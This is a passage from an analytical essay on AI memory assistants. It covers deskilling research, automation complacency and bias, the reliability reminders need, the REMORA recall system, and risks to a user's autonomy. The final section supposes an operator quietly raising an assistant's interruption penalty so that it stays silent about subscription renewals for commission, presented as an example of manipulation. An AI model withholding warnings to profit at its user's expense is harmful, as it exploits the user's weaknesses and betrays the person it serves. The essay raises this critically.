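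Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, accept the hypothesis but pay more attention to what happens when the aid is removed. They define a *cognitive extender* as something outside a person that improves her thinking, and whose removal takes away all of that improvement or more. Losing more than the improvement is atrophy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth took her tablet on 90 evenings out of 100 before she had an assistant and takes it on 98 with one. If the assistant stops working and she goes back to 90, she has lost only its help. If she drops to 80, she is worse off than if she had never used it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that developers build extenders that a person can remove without becoming helpless, and that certifiers pay particular attention to what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

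The extended mind thesis gives companies less freedom than it might seem to. If the assistant is part of Ruth's mind, switching it off is closer to injuring her than to discontinuing a product. Clowes and colleagues discuss the strict view that altering such an aid is comparable to altering a brain and always requires informed consent. They find this too simple, because a company may have a duty to install a security update, and an app may stop working if its user refuses one. They also point out that an update can undo weeks of learning, and that the device someone depends on today is unlikely to be available in ten years. Unlike Otto's notebook, an assistant depends on a company that can go out of business.

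A lapse model also fits the hypothesis badly because much of what it contains is guesswork. Ruth's instruction to cancel the trial on Thursday could count as part of her memory, but the assistant's estimate that she probably wants to cancel could not, because she has never endorsed it. Wilson and colleagues argue that when an AI system remembers for someone without the person doing anything, this looks less like extended memory and more like potentially harmful *cognitive offloading*, the use of something outside the head to reduce what one has to remember or work out. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone who starts a diet while an aid trained on her old habits keeps showing her takeaway offers, efficiently retrieving a past she is trying to change.

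### Abilities worth keeping

The opposite view is that people lose abilities they stop using, and that some of those abilities matter. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* traces the dispute to the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do more without thinking. Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army should save for decisive moments. That is a good argument for giving trivial jobs to an assistant. In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Nicholas Carr replied that people may never use the saved effort for important thoughts, because they will have lost the faculties those thoughts require.

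Carr's case rests partly on the *generation effect*, a finding from 1978 that people remember material better when they put more mental effort into memorising it. Carr reasons that anything that removes this effort will harm memory. Danaher accepts that this probably happens but denies that it is always bad. His bank began sorting his spending and suggesting savings, a job he had always hated and done badly. He no longer tries to keep track in his head, and he saves more money. To object to assistants in general, Carr would need to show either that the damage spreads beyond the task the assistant takes over or that it affects an ability worth keeping for its own sake.

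Carr argues that the loss of ability spreads, because phones and the internet already leave people too distracted for serious thought. Danaher takes this seriously but notes that AI help can also free attention. He cites research suggesting that shortages of money or time absorb people's thinking, so an assistant that took over some of the burden might leave them better able to deal with the shortage. His rule is to avoid AI help when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight.

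That rule seems too permissive for skills that people have set out to learn, because even a narrow loss is enough reason for concern. Ruth values Italian for its own sake, but if the assistant translates everything, only her Italian will suffer. That wouldn't meet Danaher's condition about widespread loss, even though Italian was the only thing she was trying to gain.

Danaher also reports David Krakauer's distinction between two kinds of aid. Skilled abacus users can do sums nearly as well without the abacus, because they have learned to picture it in their heads. People who use calculators get no better at arithmetic. Krakauer thinks AI assistants are mostly like calculators, but the same assistant can be either kind of aid. It could give Ruth the word "scontrino", or give her the first syllable and wait.

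A *boost* is an intervention that builds a person's own ability to decide or remember. Helping Ruth get into the habit of taking her tablet when she brushes her teeth is a boost, but sending her a nightly message isn't. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, who developed the idea, suggested in 2017 that one way to tell a boost from a nudge is to remove the intervention and see whether the behaviour lasts. This is almost the reverse of Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender, whose benefit ends when it is removed.

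*Scaffolding* is temporary support that helps someone learn, and *fading* is its gradual withdrawal. Wilson and colleagues count teaching someone a memory technique as scaffolding, but not telling her every morning where she left her keys. They warn that designers may call any kind of help scaffolding and so hide users' growing reliance on it. An easy check is whether the user needs the help less often than she did three months ago.

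### Performance with and without the aid

Many claims about "deskilling" mix up how well people perform with an aid, just after losing it, and months later. An aid can improve performance on one of these measures and worsen it on another.

In three experiments by Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, participants copied patterns on a screen and could look back at the original, a form of offloading that saved them from holding the pattern in mind. When the researchers made looking back harder, participants did it less and copied less well, but they remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. In the last experiment, people who had to offload as much as possible but knew the memory test was coming could almost completely make up for the memory loss. Because the researchers controlled how easily people could offload, the results can show that offloading caused the difference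 in memory. But they concern memory for particular patterns. Someone who looks up a phone number may not learn it, but may still be as good as ever at learning phone numbers.

Sam Gilbert and colleagues have studied offloaded intentions more directly. Participants drag numbered circles off a screen in order and have to remember that a few special ones must go to a particular edge. They can set a reminder by moving a special circle towards its edge in advance. In a 2020 study, remembering a special circle was worth more points without reminders than with them. If it was worth 10 points unaided and 5 with reminders, someone who remembered 60% of the special circles would average 6 points per circle unaided and at most 5 with reminders. Participants chose reminders more often than was good for their scores, and this was linked to underconfidence in their own memories. So a request from Ruth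 for a reminder is good evidence that she wants one but weaker evidence that she needs it. The study measured choices, not how reminders affect memory over time.

In Carr's favourite experiment, Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a puzzle about ferrying missionaries safely past cannibals across a river. According to Danaher, participants whose software showed them the permitted moves solved it faster at first, but those without this help later solved it more efficiently and with fewer wrong moves. Eight months afterwards, the unaided group was also better at recalling how to solve it. This is one of the few results on lasting differences, though a river puzzle is very different from everyday tasks.

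Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger randomised experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Compared with the book group, practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. In the exam that followed, without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group. Those who had received hints did about as well as the book group, so the hints avoided most of the harm but produced no clear gain in the exam. A company that judged its tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students had learned.

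Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The engineers did two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports average scores of 50% in the AI group and 67% in the other (p = 0.01), with the widest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

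According to The Decoder, participants without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. How people used the AI may also have mattered. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, and the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking better questions would have prevented the loss. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the experiment does show that access reduced learning in this setting. It doesn't show how much either group remembered months later, or whether AI erodes a skill that someone already has.

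Studies of colonoscopy address that last question more directly. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A Polish study published in 2025 compared examinations done without the software before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. That fall of 6 percentage points, for which HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, could mean missed cancers.

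Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study can't establish that AI was the cause, because it compared two periods and other things may have changed between them. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about blaming AI alone. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could also lower the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes such findings as a signal worth testing rather than demonstrated harm.

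A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better than the rate before AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

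Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill, but the experienced doctors' results don't rule out a loss. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The low end would mean a detection rate of about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. An editorial about a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports a more hopeful sign that doctors may learn from the software over time. Together, the colonoscopy studies make skill loss a real possibility but don't show that it is usual.

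The best evidence on what happens after reminders are taken away comes from the NeuroPage trial of people with brain injuries. Seven weeks after returning the pager, most of those who had improved with it were still doing significantly better than at the start of the trial. The pager may have helped them build routines that they could follow without it. Some may also have been recovering anyway, and they had good reason to keep up the tasks because they had chosen them.

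A 2025 meta-analysis by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin combined 57 studies of technology use and cognitive ageing, covering more than 411,000 adults. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, which counts against the idea that everyday technology causes widespread mental decline in older people. But the studies were observational, and people may stop using technology because their cognition is declining. The studies also covered technology use in general, so a woman who emails her friends and reads the news online would count as a user even if she remembered all her appointments without a device.

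There is good evidence that help can impair learning, at least when the help supplies answers, but the evidence that it erodes established skills is mixed. None of these researchers gave people with ordinary memories daily reminders for months and then stopped the reminders. A company could run this experiment on low-stakes chores, with users' consent. It would need to compare people who had received reminders with people who hadn't, both on the first day after the reminders stopped and several months later.

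### Guessing and getting it right first time

An assistant that helps someone keep an ability has to decide how much error to allow. For people with ordinary memories, *retrieval practice*, trying to recall something instead of looking at it again, usually works well. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. Those who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). An assistant that judged its teaching by what Ruth knew at the end of the lesson would wrongly choose rereading.

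Guessing can be harmful for people with *amnesia*, a severe loss of the ability to form new memories. In 1994, Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson compared two ways of teaching words. In one, people heard the first letters, such as "QU", and guessed before hearing the answer, "quote". In the other, called *errorless learning*, they heard the answer straight away and wrote it down. Errorless learning helped people with amnesia more than it helped others. Baddeley and Wilson suggested that a wrong guess leaves a trace in anyone's memory, but most people also remember the correction. Someone with amnesia may forget the correction but keep the trace, so the mistake feels familiar next time and they repeat it.

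The help given in errorless learning can be temporary. In the *method of vanishing cues*, a teacher gives a whole word and removes letters one at a time as the learner succeeds. In *spaced retrieval*, the learner recalls a fact after a very short delay, then after increasingly long ones, returning to a shorter delay after a mistake. Both are forms of fading that combine recall with a low rate of error.

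The advantage of avoiding errors isn't certain outside the laboratory. A German trial published in 2017 taught everyday tasks to 161 people with dementia, either without errors or by trial and error, and found no significant difference in how well they did. This may be because a task like coffee-making gives more cues than a list of words, and because the teachers in both groups gave patient individual help. So an assistant shouldn't choose a teaching method from the diagnosis alone. It should notice whether the person repeats earlier mistakes, and give the answer first if she does.

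### Choosing between practice and replacement

The user's wishes matter most here. Ruth is paying for Italian lessons because she wants to speak Italian, whereas she takes her tablet to avoid a clot. Another person might take pride in keeping her own appointments and want help only when she is about to miss one. An assistant can't infer these wishes from the number of lapses. It has to ask about particular abilities, since hardly anyone has a general opinion on offloading.

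Whether practice can restore the ability matters too. If an injury has left someone unable to form new memories, a reliable aid is better than making her struggle to remember, which is unkind and probably useless. Someone in the early stages of a progressive illness may be able to keep an ability by using it, but not recover it after months of disuse. Ruth, by contrast, can drop Italian for the summer and relearn most of it in the autumn, so a mistake about how much to help her is easy to correct.

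Whether practice is worthwhile also depends on how much harm errors would do during it and how often the aid will be unavailable. In an invented example, Ruth forgets her tablet on 30% of evenings without a reminder, and a month of remembering for herself would reduce that to 15% for the following year. Her assistant is unavailable on 2% of evenings, or about seven a year, so the practice would prevent about one missed tablet (7.3 × 0.15 = 1.1). If the assistant simply stayed silent for the month, and she forgot on 20% of evenings on average as she improved, she would miss six tablets during practice, more than the practice would later prevent.

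Suppose instead that the assistant waits until half past nine and reminds her only if she hasn't taken the tablet, and that one reminder in 20 fails to reach her. She still practises remembering every evening of the month, but the expected number of missed tablets falls from six to 0.3, fewer than the practice prevents. Autominder's backup reminders let users practise remembering tasks that would be too dangerous to practise without them.

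The calculation depends on how often the assistant is unavailable. Danaher thinks people rarely lose their whole network of devices, so preparing for that may waste effort. That is fair for the network, but a particular assistant can fail because of a flat battery, a lost password, an update or a company's decision to close the service. If Ruth often left her phone upstairs and missed a fifth of her reminders, the same practice would prevent about 11 missed tablets a year. For something this important, though, adding a second aid is often better than improving memory, and a cheap alarm clock beside the pill box might prevent more missed tablets than the practice would.

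Ruth's three cases come out differently:

| | The tablet | The free trial | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruth wants | To have taken it | Not to pay for what she doesn't use | To speak it herself |
| Whether practice would help | Probably, if she builds a routine | Not much, since renewals are rare and all different | Yes |
| Cost of an error while practising | A higher risk of a clot | A month's fee | A moment's embarrassment |
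| When the assistant is absent | On occasional evenings | Seldom when it matters | In most conversations |
| Best approach | A routine with a late reminder | Let the assistant keep track | Hints that fade |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to show how one tool can replace, extend or teach its user. If Ruth gives the assistant a whole letter to translate, it replaces her. If she writes the letter herself and asks about the phrases she finds hard, it extends her, and the result may be better than either could manage alone. If she studies how it rephrased her sentences and uses the new phrases next time, it has taught her, and she no longer needs its help with them. She may want all three in the same week. When she is returning a jacket with a queue behind her, the assistant should just tell her that the Italian for "receipt" is "scontrino".

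The assistant can test her on the word the next day. At first it might show her the word and ask her to say it, then give only the first syllable, then wait longer before giving that syllable, and finally give no hint. The forgetting curve can help with the timing, since the best moment to ask is when she can probably still recall the word, but only with effort. If she fails twice in a row, the assistant should go back a step. If she begins waiting for the syllable without trying to recall the word, the assistant should give it later or not at all.

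The assistant could help Ruth put her pill box beside her toothbrush, then move the reminder to take her tablet from nine o'clock to half past. Her doctor or pharmacist should decide how late the reminder can safely be. If the sensor doesn't clearly show whether she has opened the box, the assistant should ask her before it prompts her. The late reminder should stay however well she does, just as Autominder's planner was never allowed to remove a reminder for a critical activity.

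The later reminder also lets the assistant track the share of evenings on which Ruth takes the tablet before the reminder. If that share rises from 70% to 90% over two months, the routine is working. If it falls to 40%, she has probably learned to wait for the reminder, even though the record of tablets taken may still look perfect.

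## Keeping users ready for the assistant's own failures

Once Ruth has learned to wait for the half-past-nine reminder, an evening without one is riskier than it was before she had an assistant. Her phone may be flat, or the assistant may skip the reminder because a faulty sensor has registered her tablet as taken. Her added risk comes from what researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call *automation complacency*, the habit of checking an automated system less because it usually works. A related problem, *automation bias*, is giving too much weight to a system's output and too little to other evidence.

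Two kinds of error result. In an *omission error*, a person misses something because no alert came. Ruth makes one if the reminder fails and she goes to bed without taking her tablet. In a *commission error*, a person does something wrong because the system told her to. Ruth makes one if the assistant wrongly reports that tonight's compartment is still full and she takes a second tablet. Either error could harm her, so a company can't make the assistant safe just by having it remind her more often.

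*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied. But people watched for malfunctions very well when that was their only task, however reliable the system was, so complacency seems to depend on having other things to do.

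That experiment had no group working without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one that did. Eighty students flew a similar simulator, half of them with an aid that alerted them when an instrument or map needed a response. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

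Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. They guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so these errors didn't come from thinking it was perfect. Students with the aid did much worse than those without it on the events it missed, but they still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

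The same trade-off appears across 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The more the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it broke down. Performance after a breakdown suffered most when the automation had chosen what to do as well as interpreting the situation, though only two experiments tested this. If Ruth may one day have to manage her subscriptions alone, this finding is a reason for an assistant to tell her about a renewal and leave the decision to her.

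In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't overcome it. They explain both complacency and automation bias largely by where people direct their attention.

### People checking language models

Language models make commission errors easier because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six fictional cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered recommendations with no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those offered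 recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

Doctors in the trial did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong than when it was all correct, but the trial had no group without AI. The second group lacked correct help on three cases, so it would probably have scored lower even if the doctors had ignored every planted error. The 12-point gap therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, and only the harm done by wrong advice counts as automation bias.

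People who aren't experts may accept even more. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI system do one's reasoning. The 1,372 participants in their three experiments accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, as Kyle Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Faulty AI reduced accuracy whether or not people were short of time or had an incentive to do well. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often.

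Whether users correct an assistant's mistakes also depends on how much work it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If Ruth has to open three menus to tell the assistant that it has misread the pill box, she will probably leave some of its mistakes uncorrected.

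Experts who form their own view first seem to resist wrong AI advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance of giving up a right answer after wrong advice must be higher.

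Earlier studies of AI advice also had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and the evidence of bias among similar experts in the other nine was much weaker. Ruth cares about her health and knows her own routine, so she may be better than a student in a simulator at rejecting a wrong instruction. If she has just swallowed her tablet, she is unlikely to take another because of a reminder on her phone, but by bedtime she may be less sure that she took the first.

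### When the failure is silence

None of that knowledge helps Ruth much when the assistant fails to remind her. The students in the flight simulator only had to look at the accurate instruments in front of them. Ruth has a clock and a pill box, but nothing prompts her to look at them. She would have to remember the tablet to check whether the reminder had failed, and forgetting the tablet is the lapse she wants to avoid.

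The laboratory results may exaggerate her risk in other ways. She isn't steering an aircraft, and people in the 1993 experiment caught failures well when they had nothing else to do. She may notice on a quiet evening that it is getting late and she hasn't heard from the assistant, though she probably won't if she has guests at the table.

If an alarm sounds every night at nine, Ruth can notice when it doesn't. An assistant with a lapse model removes that cue because it reminds her only when it predicts she will forget. If she hears nothing, the assistant may have detected that she took the tablet, predicted that she would remember by herself, or stopped working, and she can't tell which. The better the assistant becomes at avoiding needless reminders, the longer a breakdown can go unnoticed. Jogger's formula doesn't include this drawback of reducing interruptions.

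*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines a similar problem in breast screening, where software marks areas of an X-ray that a specialist might overlook. The software helped some specialists with some cases but made others more likely to miss a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency is often the wrong explanation. Dismissing false marks leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Specialists may also want stronger evidence before acting on an area the software hasn't marked. Someone who would otherwise have recalled a patient because of a slightly suspicious shadow may wait to see whether the software marks it, then let it go if it doesn't.

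Ruth could do the same. At nine she has a vague feeling that she should be doing something. Before she had the assistant, she would have got up to check. Now she may reason that the assistant would have reminded her if it mattered. She could think this even without trusting the assistant very much, since the screening specialists who showed these effects also reported distrusting their software. Asking users how much they trust the assistant would therefore be a poor way to measure how much they depend on it.

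### How reliable a reminder has to be

A simple calculation shows when this kind of dependence outweighs the help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth remembers her tablet on 80% of evenings when she has no assistant. She takes it on 98% of evenings when a reminder arrives, but on only 40% when she is expecting a reminder and none comes. If r is the share of evenings on which the reminder arrives, then:

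share of tablets taken = r × 0.98 + (1 − r) × 0.40

At 90% reliability, the result is 0.882 + 0.04, or about 92%, so the assistant helps. At 60%, it is 0.588 + 0.16, or about 75%, and she would be better off without the assistant. The two options are equal when reliability is 0.40 / 0.58, or about 69%.

Even if the assistant works on 90% of evenings, each failure leaves Ruth worse off than an ordinary evening without an assistant. Over 100 evenings, she would miss 20 tablets unaided and about eight with the assistant. Six of those eight would fall on the ten evenings when it failed, compared with two on the same evenings if she had never had it. The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread out. If they come as a three-day outage that she doesn't notice, and each evening is independent, the chance that she misses all three tablets is about 22% (0.6³), compared with less than 1%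 (0.2³) unaided.

The 40% is the least certain of these numbers. *Let it go*, a paper on how trusted reminders affect memory for intentions, distinguishes *duplicative* from *substitutive* offloading. In duplicative offloading, a person who sets a reminder still keeps the intention in mind, so Ruth would remember 80% of the time even when the reminder failed, and she could never do worse with the assistant than without it. In substitutive offloading, a trusted reminder replaces some of her own effort, so when it fails she does worse than if she had never had it. The calculation assumes substitution. If she still remembered on 60% of the evenings when the reminder failed, the break-even reliability would fall to 53%, and if she remembered on only 20%, it would rise to 77%.

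Many participants in the NeuroPage trial kept up their tasks after returning their pagers, but they knew the pagers were gone. Someone whose reminder fails without warning doesn't know she needs to make extra effort, so the trial doesn't show how well users would cope with such a failure.

Reliability here should mean how often Ruth gets a reminder when she needs one. A company's servers may run 99.9% of the time, and Ruth may still miss far more than 0.1% of her reminders because she leaves the phone upstairs or the assistant misjudges her evening. A fixed nightly message should easily exceed 69%. Help that depends on finding the right memory and the right moment may not. The best system on MemoProBench's main test passed fewer than half of the clips. The danger is that Ruth gets used to the nightly message and starts expecting the assistant to catch everything else too.

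### False answers about one's own past

An assistant can also fail by giving an answer it shouldn't. Suppose Ruth asks, "What did the pharmacist say about ibuprofen?" She can look up whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, but she can check the assistant's account of the conversation only against her own memory, and she asked because she couldn't remember.

A false answer may then change the memory. In 2024, Samantha Chan and colleagues at MIT showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked some of them misleading questions. People questioned by a chatbot that ran on a language model immediately formed about three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and the number was much the same a week later. The researchers designed the chatbot to confirm wrong answers, so the experiment shows that such a system can create false memories, but not how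 often an honest assistant would. A video of strangers is also different from one's own life. But if something similar happened to Ruth, correcting the assistant's records a week later might not correct her memory.

REMORA (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Salim Habib University in Karachi, is designed to prevent the assistant from inventing such answers. It is a phone and web app that records conversations with consent, transcribes them and identifies the speakers. It then extracts details that may matter later, such as appointments, instructions and where someone put an object. It saves each detail with a short summary, the original words, the time, the speaker and a pointer to the conversation it came from.

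When the user asks a question, the software searches these records in several ways, matching words, meaning, people, time and place. Each search produces a ranked list, and a record earns 1/(60 + rank) points from each list it appears in. A record that comes first in one list and third in another scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A language model receives the highest-scoring records, with instructions to answer only from them and to say that the memory isn't available if they don't contain the answer. The user sees the answer along with the conversation and time it came from.

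The refusal is the least reliable part. A search for a lease that nobody discussed will still return the closest records it can find, so the language model has to detect that none of them answers the question. Jawaid and colleagues want to add a minimum search score so that the refusal wouldn't depend on the language model. This cut-off would have to use the underlying similarity measure rather than the rank scores, because the top record in a list gets 1/61 however poor a match it is.

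A pointer to a source can't help if the source is wrong. In tests on public recordings of people reading aloud in English, the transcription got 5.7% of words wrong when the sound was clean and about 10% wrong in a simulated echoing room. It usually substituted another word and rarely left a gap. If it turned the pharmacist's "can't" into "can", Ruth would get a confident answer, correctly linked to a false record. Keeping a recording of the sentence would let her check, but would also mean storing the pharmacist's voice. REMORA's pointers currently lead to the whole conversation rather than the sentence, which makes checking slower.

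REMORA also shows the user when it has failed to process a recording. Jawaid and colleagues think a memory assistant fails worst when someone believes it has saved a conversation and it hasn't. If Ruth knows that the pharmacy recording failed, she can phone the pharmacist.

The evidence for REMORA is thin so far. In a survey of 50 people, 46 said they sometimes or always forget important points from conversations, but the only other answer was "never". Thirty-two said yes or maybe when asked if they would be comfortable with an assistant that listened with their consent. Ten people with self-reported memory difficulties each tried REMORA in one session of scripted scenarios, including one that asked about something it had never recorded. Direct questions "usually" brought up the right memory, but the paper gives no success rates. Jawaid and colleagues have built a test with 250 questions,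 70 of them unanswerable, but haven't reported REMORA's results on it, so they make no claim about how often it answers truthfully or refuses correctly.

Other research supports showing people the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers about documents were true. Those who saw relevant passages from the document checked more efficiently and relied on the AI less than people who had only the full document. Those who saw an AI-written explanation also worked more efficiently, but they relied on the AI more and missed errors. For answers that combined several facts, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone. So Ruth should see the pharmacist's own words, and when a question draws on three appointments, an extract from each may not be enough.

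### Reducing overtrust

Stating how reliable the assistant is, the simplest remedy, may not be enough, because the flight students knew that their aid could fail and still followed it. Skitka's second experiment tested stronger measures with 144 students. Neither telling them that they *must* check every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a significant difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training can't prevent automation bias, but Skitka's result suggests that it can reduce commission errors by about a third.

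Warnings attached to language models have a similar weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people received AI advice while solving logic problems and estimating quantities from pictures. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words each reduced overreliance in some versions of the experiment. Neither generally improved their ability to tell when to rely on the AI, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. A specific warning, such as "I can't remind you when your phone is off", would probably be more useful to Ruth because she can act on it.

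Asking the user first has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that people overrely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. The assistant could ask Ruth whether she has taken her tablet before telling her what the sensor shows. If her answer and the sensor disagree, she can look in the box. The assistant could also ask what she remembers of the pharmacist's advice before reading out the record, because once she has heard the record, her memory is no longer an independent check on it. The experts judging tissue samples also answered first and still gave up 38 right answers, so asking first reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. It also takes time, so it suits medicines better than shopping lists. For someone with amnesia, who may remember a wrong guess and forget the correction, the assistant should read out the record straight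 away. Asking first also doesn't help when the assistant has stopped working and can't ask.

A company could instead vary its support, since people in the 1993 experiment stayed more alert when reliability kept changing. But with the invented rates, Ruth would miss about six more tablets in 100 evenings if the assistant skipped one reminder in ten without warning, and about two more if it told her in advance that she wouldn't get a reminder that evening. A late backup reminder would reduce that further.

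Announcing outages is much safer. If Ruth always knew when the reminder had failed, and on those evenings remembered as well as she did before she had an assistant, even a very unreliable assistant could never leave her worse off. The table uses the same invented rates. The alarm clock in the last row works on 95% of evenings, fails independently of the assistant, and is as effective as a reminder when it works.

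| | Assistant 90% reliable | Assistant 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth learns of no failures | 92% | 75% |
| She learns of half of them | 94% | 83% |
| She learns of all of them | 96% | 91% |
| She learns of none, but also has an alarm clock | 98% | 97% |

A phone can't alert Ruth once its battery is flat. One solution is a small light on the pill box that stays green while the assistant is working and goes out when the box loses contact with it. The light lets her notice a failure without interrupting her, although she may stop looking at it after a few months. The company can also text her when its service fails, provided the message doesn't depend on the part that has broken.

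When the stakes are high, a second safeguard is the strongest remedy if it is independent of the first. A second app on the same phone would fail with the first when the battery died. Another person may help less than expected. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students made no fewer errors than students working alone, though the second student also had arithmetic to do. Ruth's daughter has a job, and if she assumes that the assistant is watching while Ruth assumes that her daughter is, neither may check. The alarm clock rings whether or not Ruth has taken the tablet, so it could prompt her to take a second one. It is safer beside a pill box with a compartment for each day, where she can see whether tonight's is empty.

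A company can measure dependence without causing any failures, because some will happen anyway. If the pill-box sensor keeps recording while the reminders are down, the company can see how often Ruth took her tablet on those evenings. To compare that figure with how she did before she had reminders, it needs to collect a baseline, with her consent, when she first gets the assistant. If she used to remember 80% of the time and now remembers 40% on evenings when the reminders fail, she needs a second safeguard, even if she takes her tablets more regularly overall than she ever has.

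## Keeping predicted lapses from being used against the user

A record of how often Ruth forgets is useful to anyone who profits from her forgetting. Before her assistant checked what she had been watching, it estimated a 0.60 chance that she would forget to cancel an unwanted trial, just high enough to make a warning worth the interruption. For the streaming company, that is also the chance of collecting a month's fee for a service she doesn't want. With this figure for every customer, the company could offer free trials to the people most likely to forget to cancel, and avoid emailing them in the week before renewal.

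The assistant's operator could profit without passing the estimate to anyone. Suppose the operator earns a commission on subscriptions. If it raises the penalty for interrupting Ruth about renewals from 5 points to 8, the value of warning her falls from 2.2 to −0.8, so the assistant says nothing. To an outsider, the change would look like an effort to avoid disturbing her.

### What counts as manipulation

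*Manipulation* is, roughly, influence that exploits a weakness in someone's thinking or attention rather than giving them reasons, though philosophers disagree about the details. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. They think it can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. Their definition suits models that predict lapses, since a prediction that a user will overlook Friday's deadline describes a vulnerability precisely.

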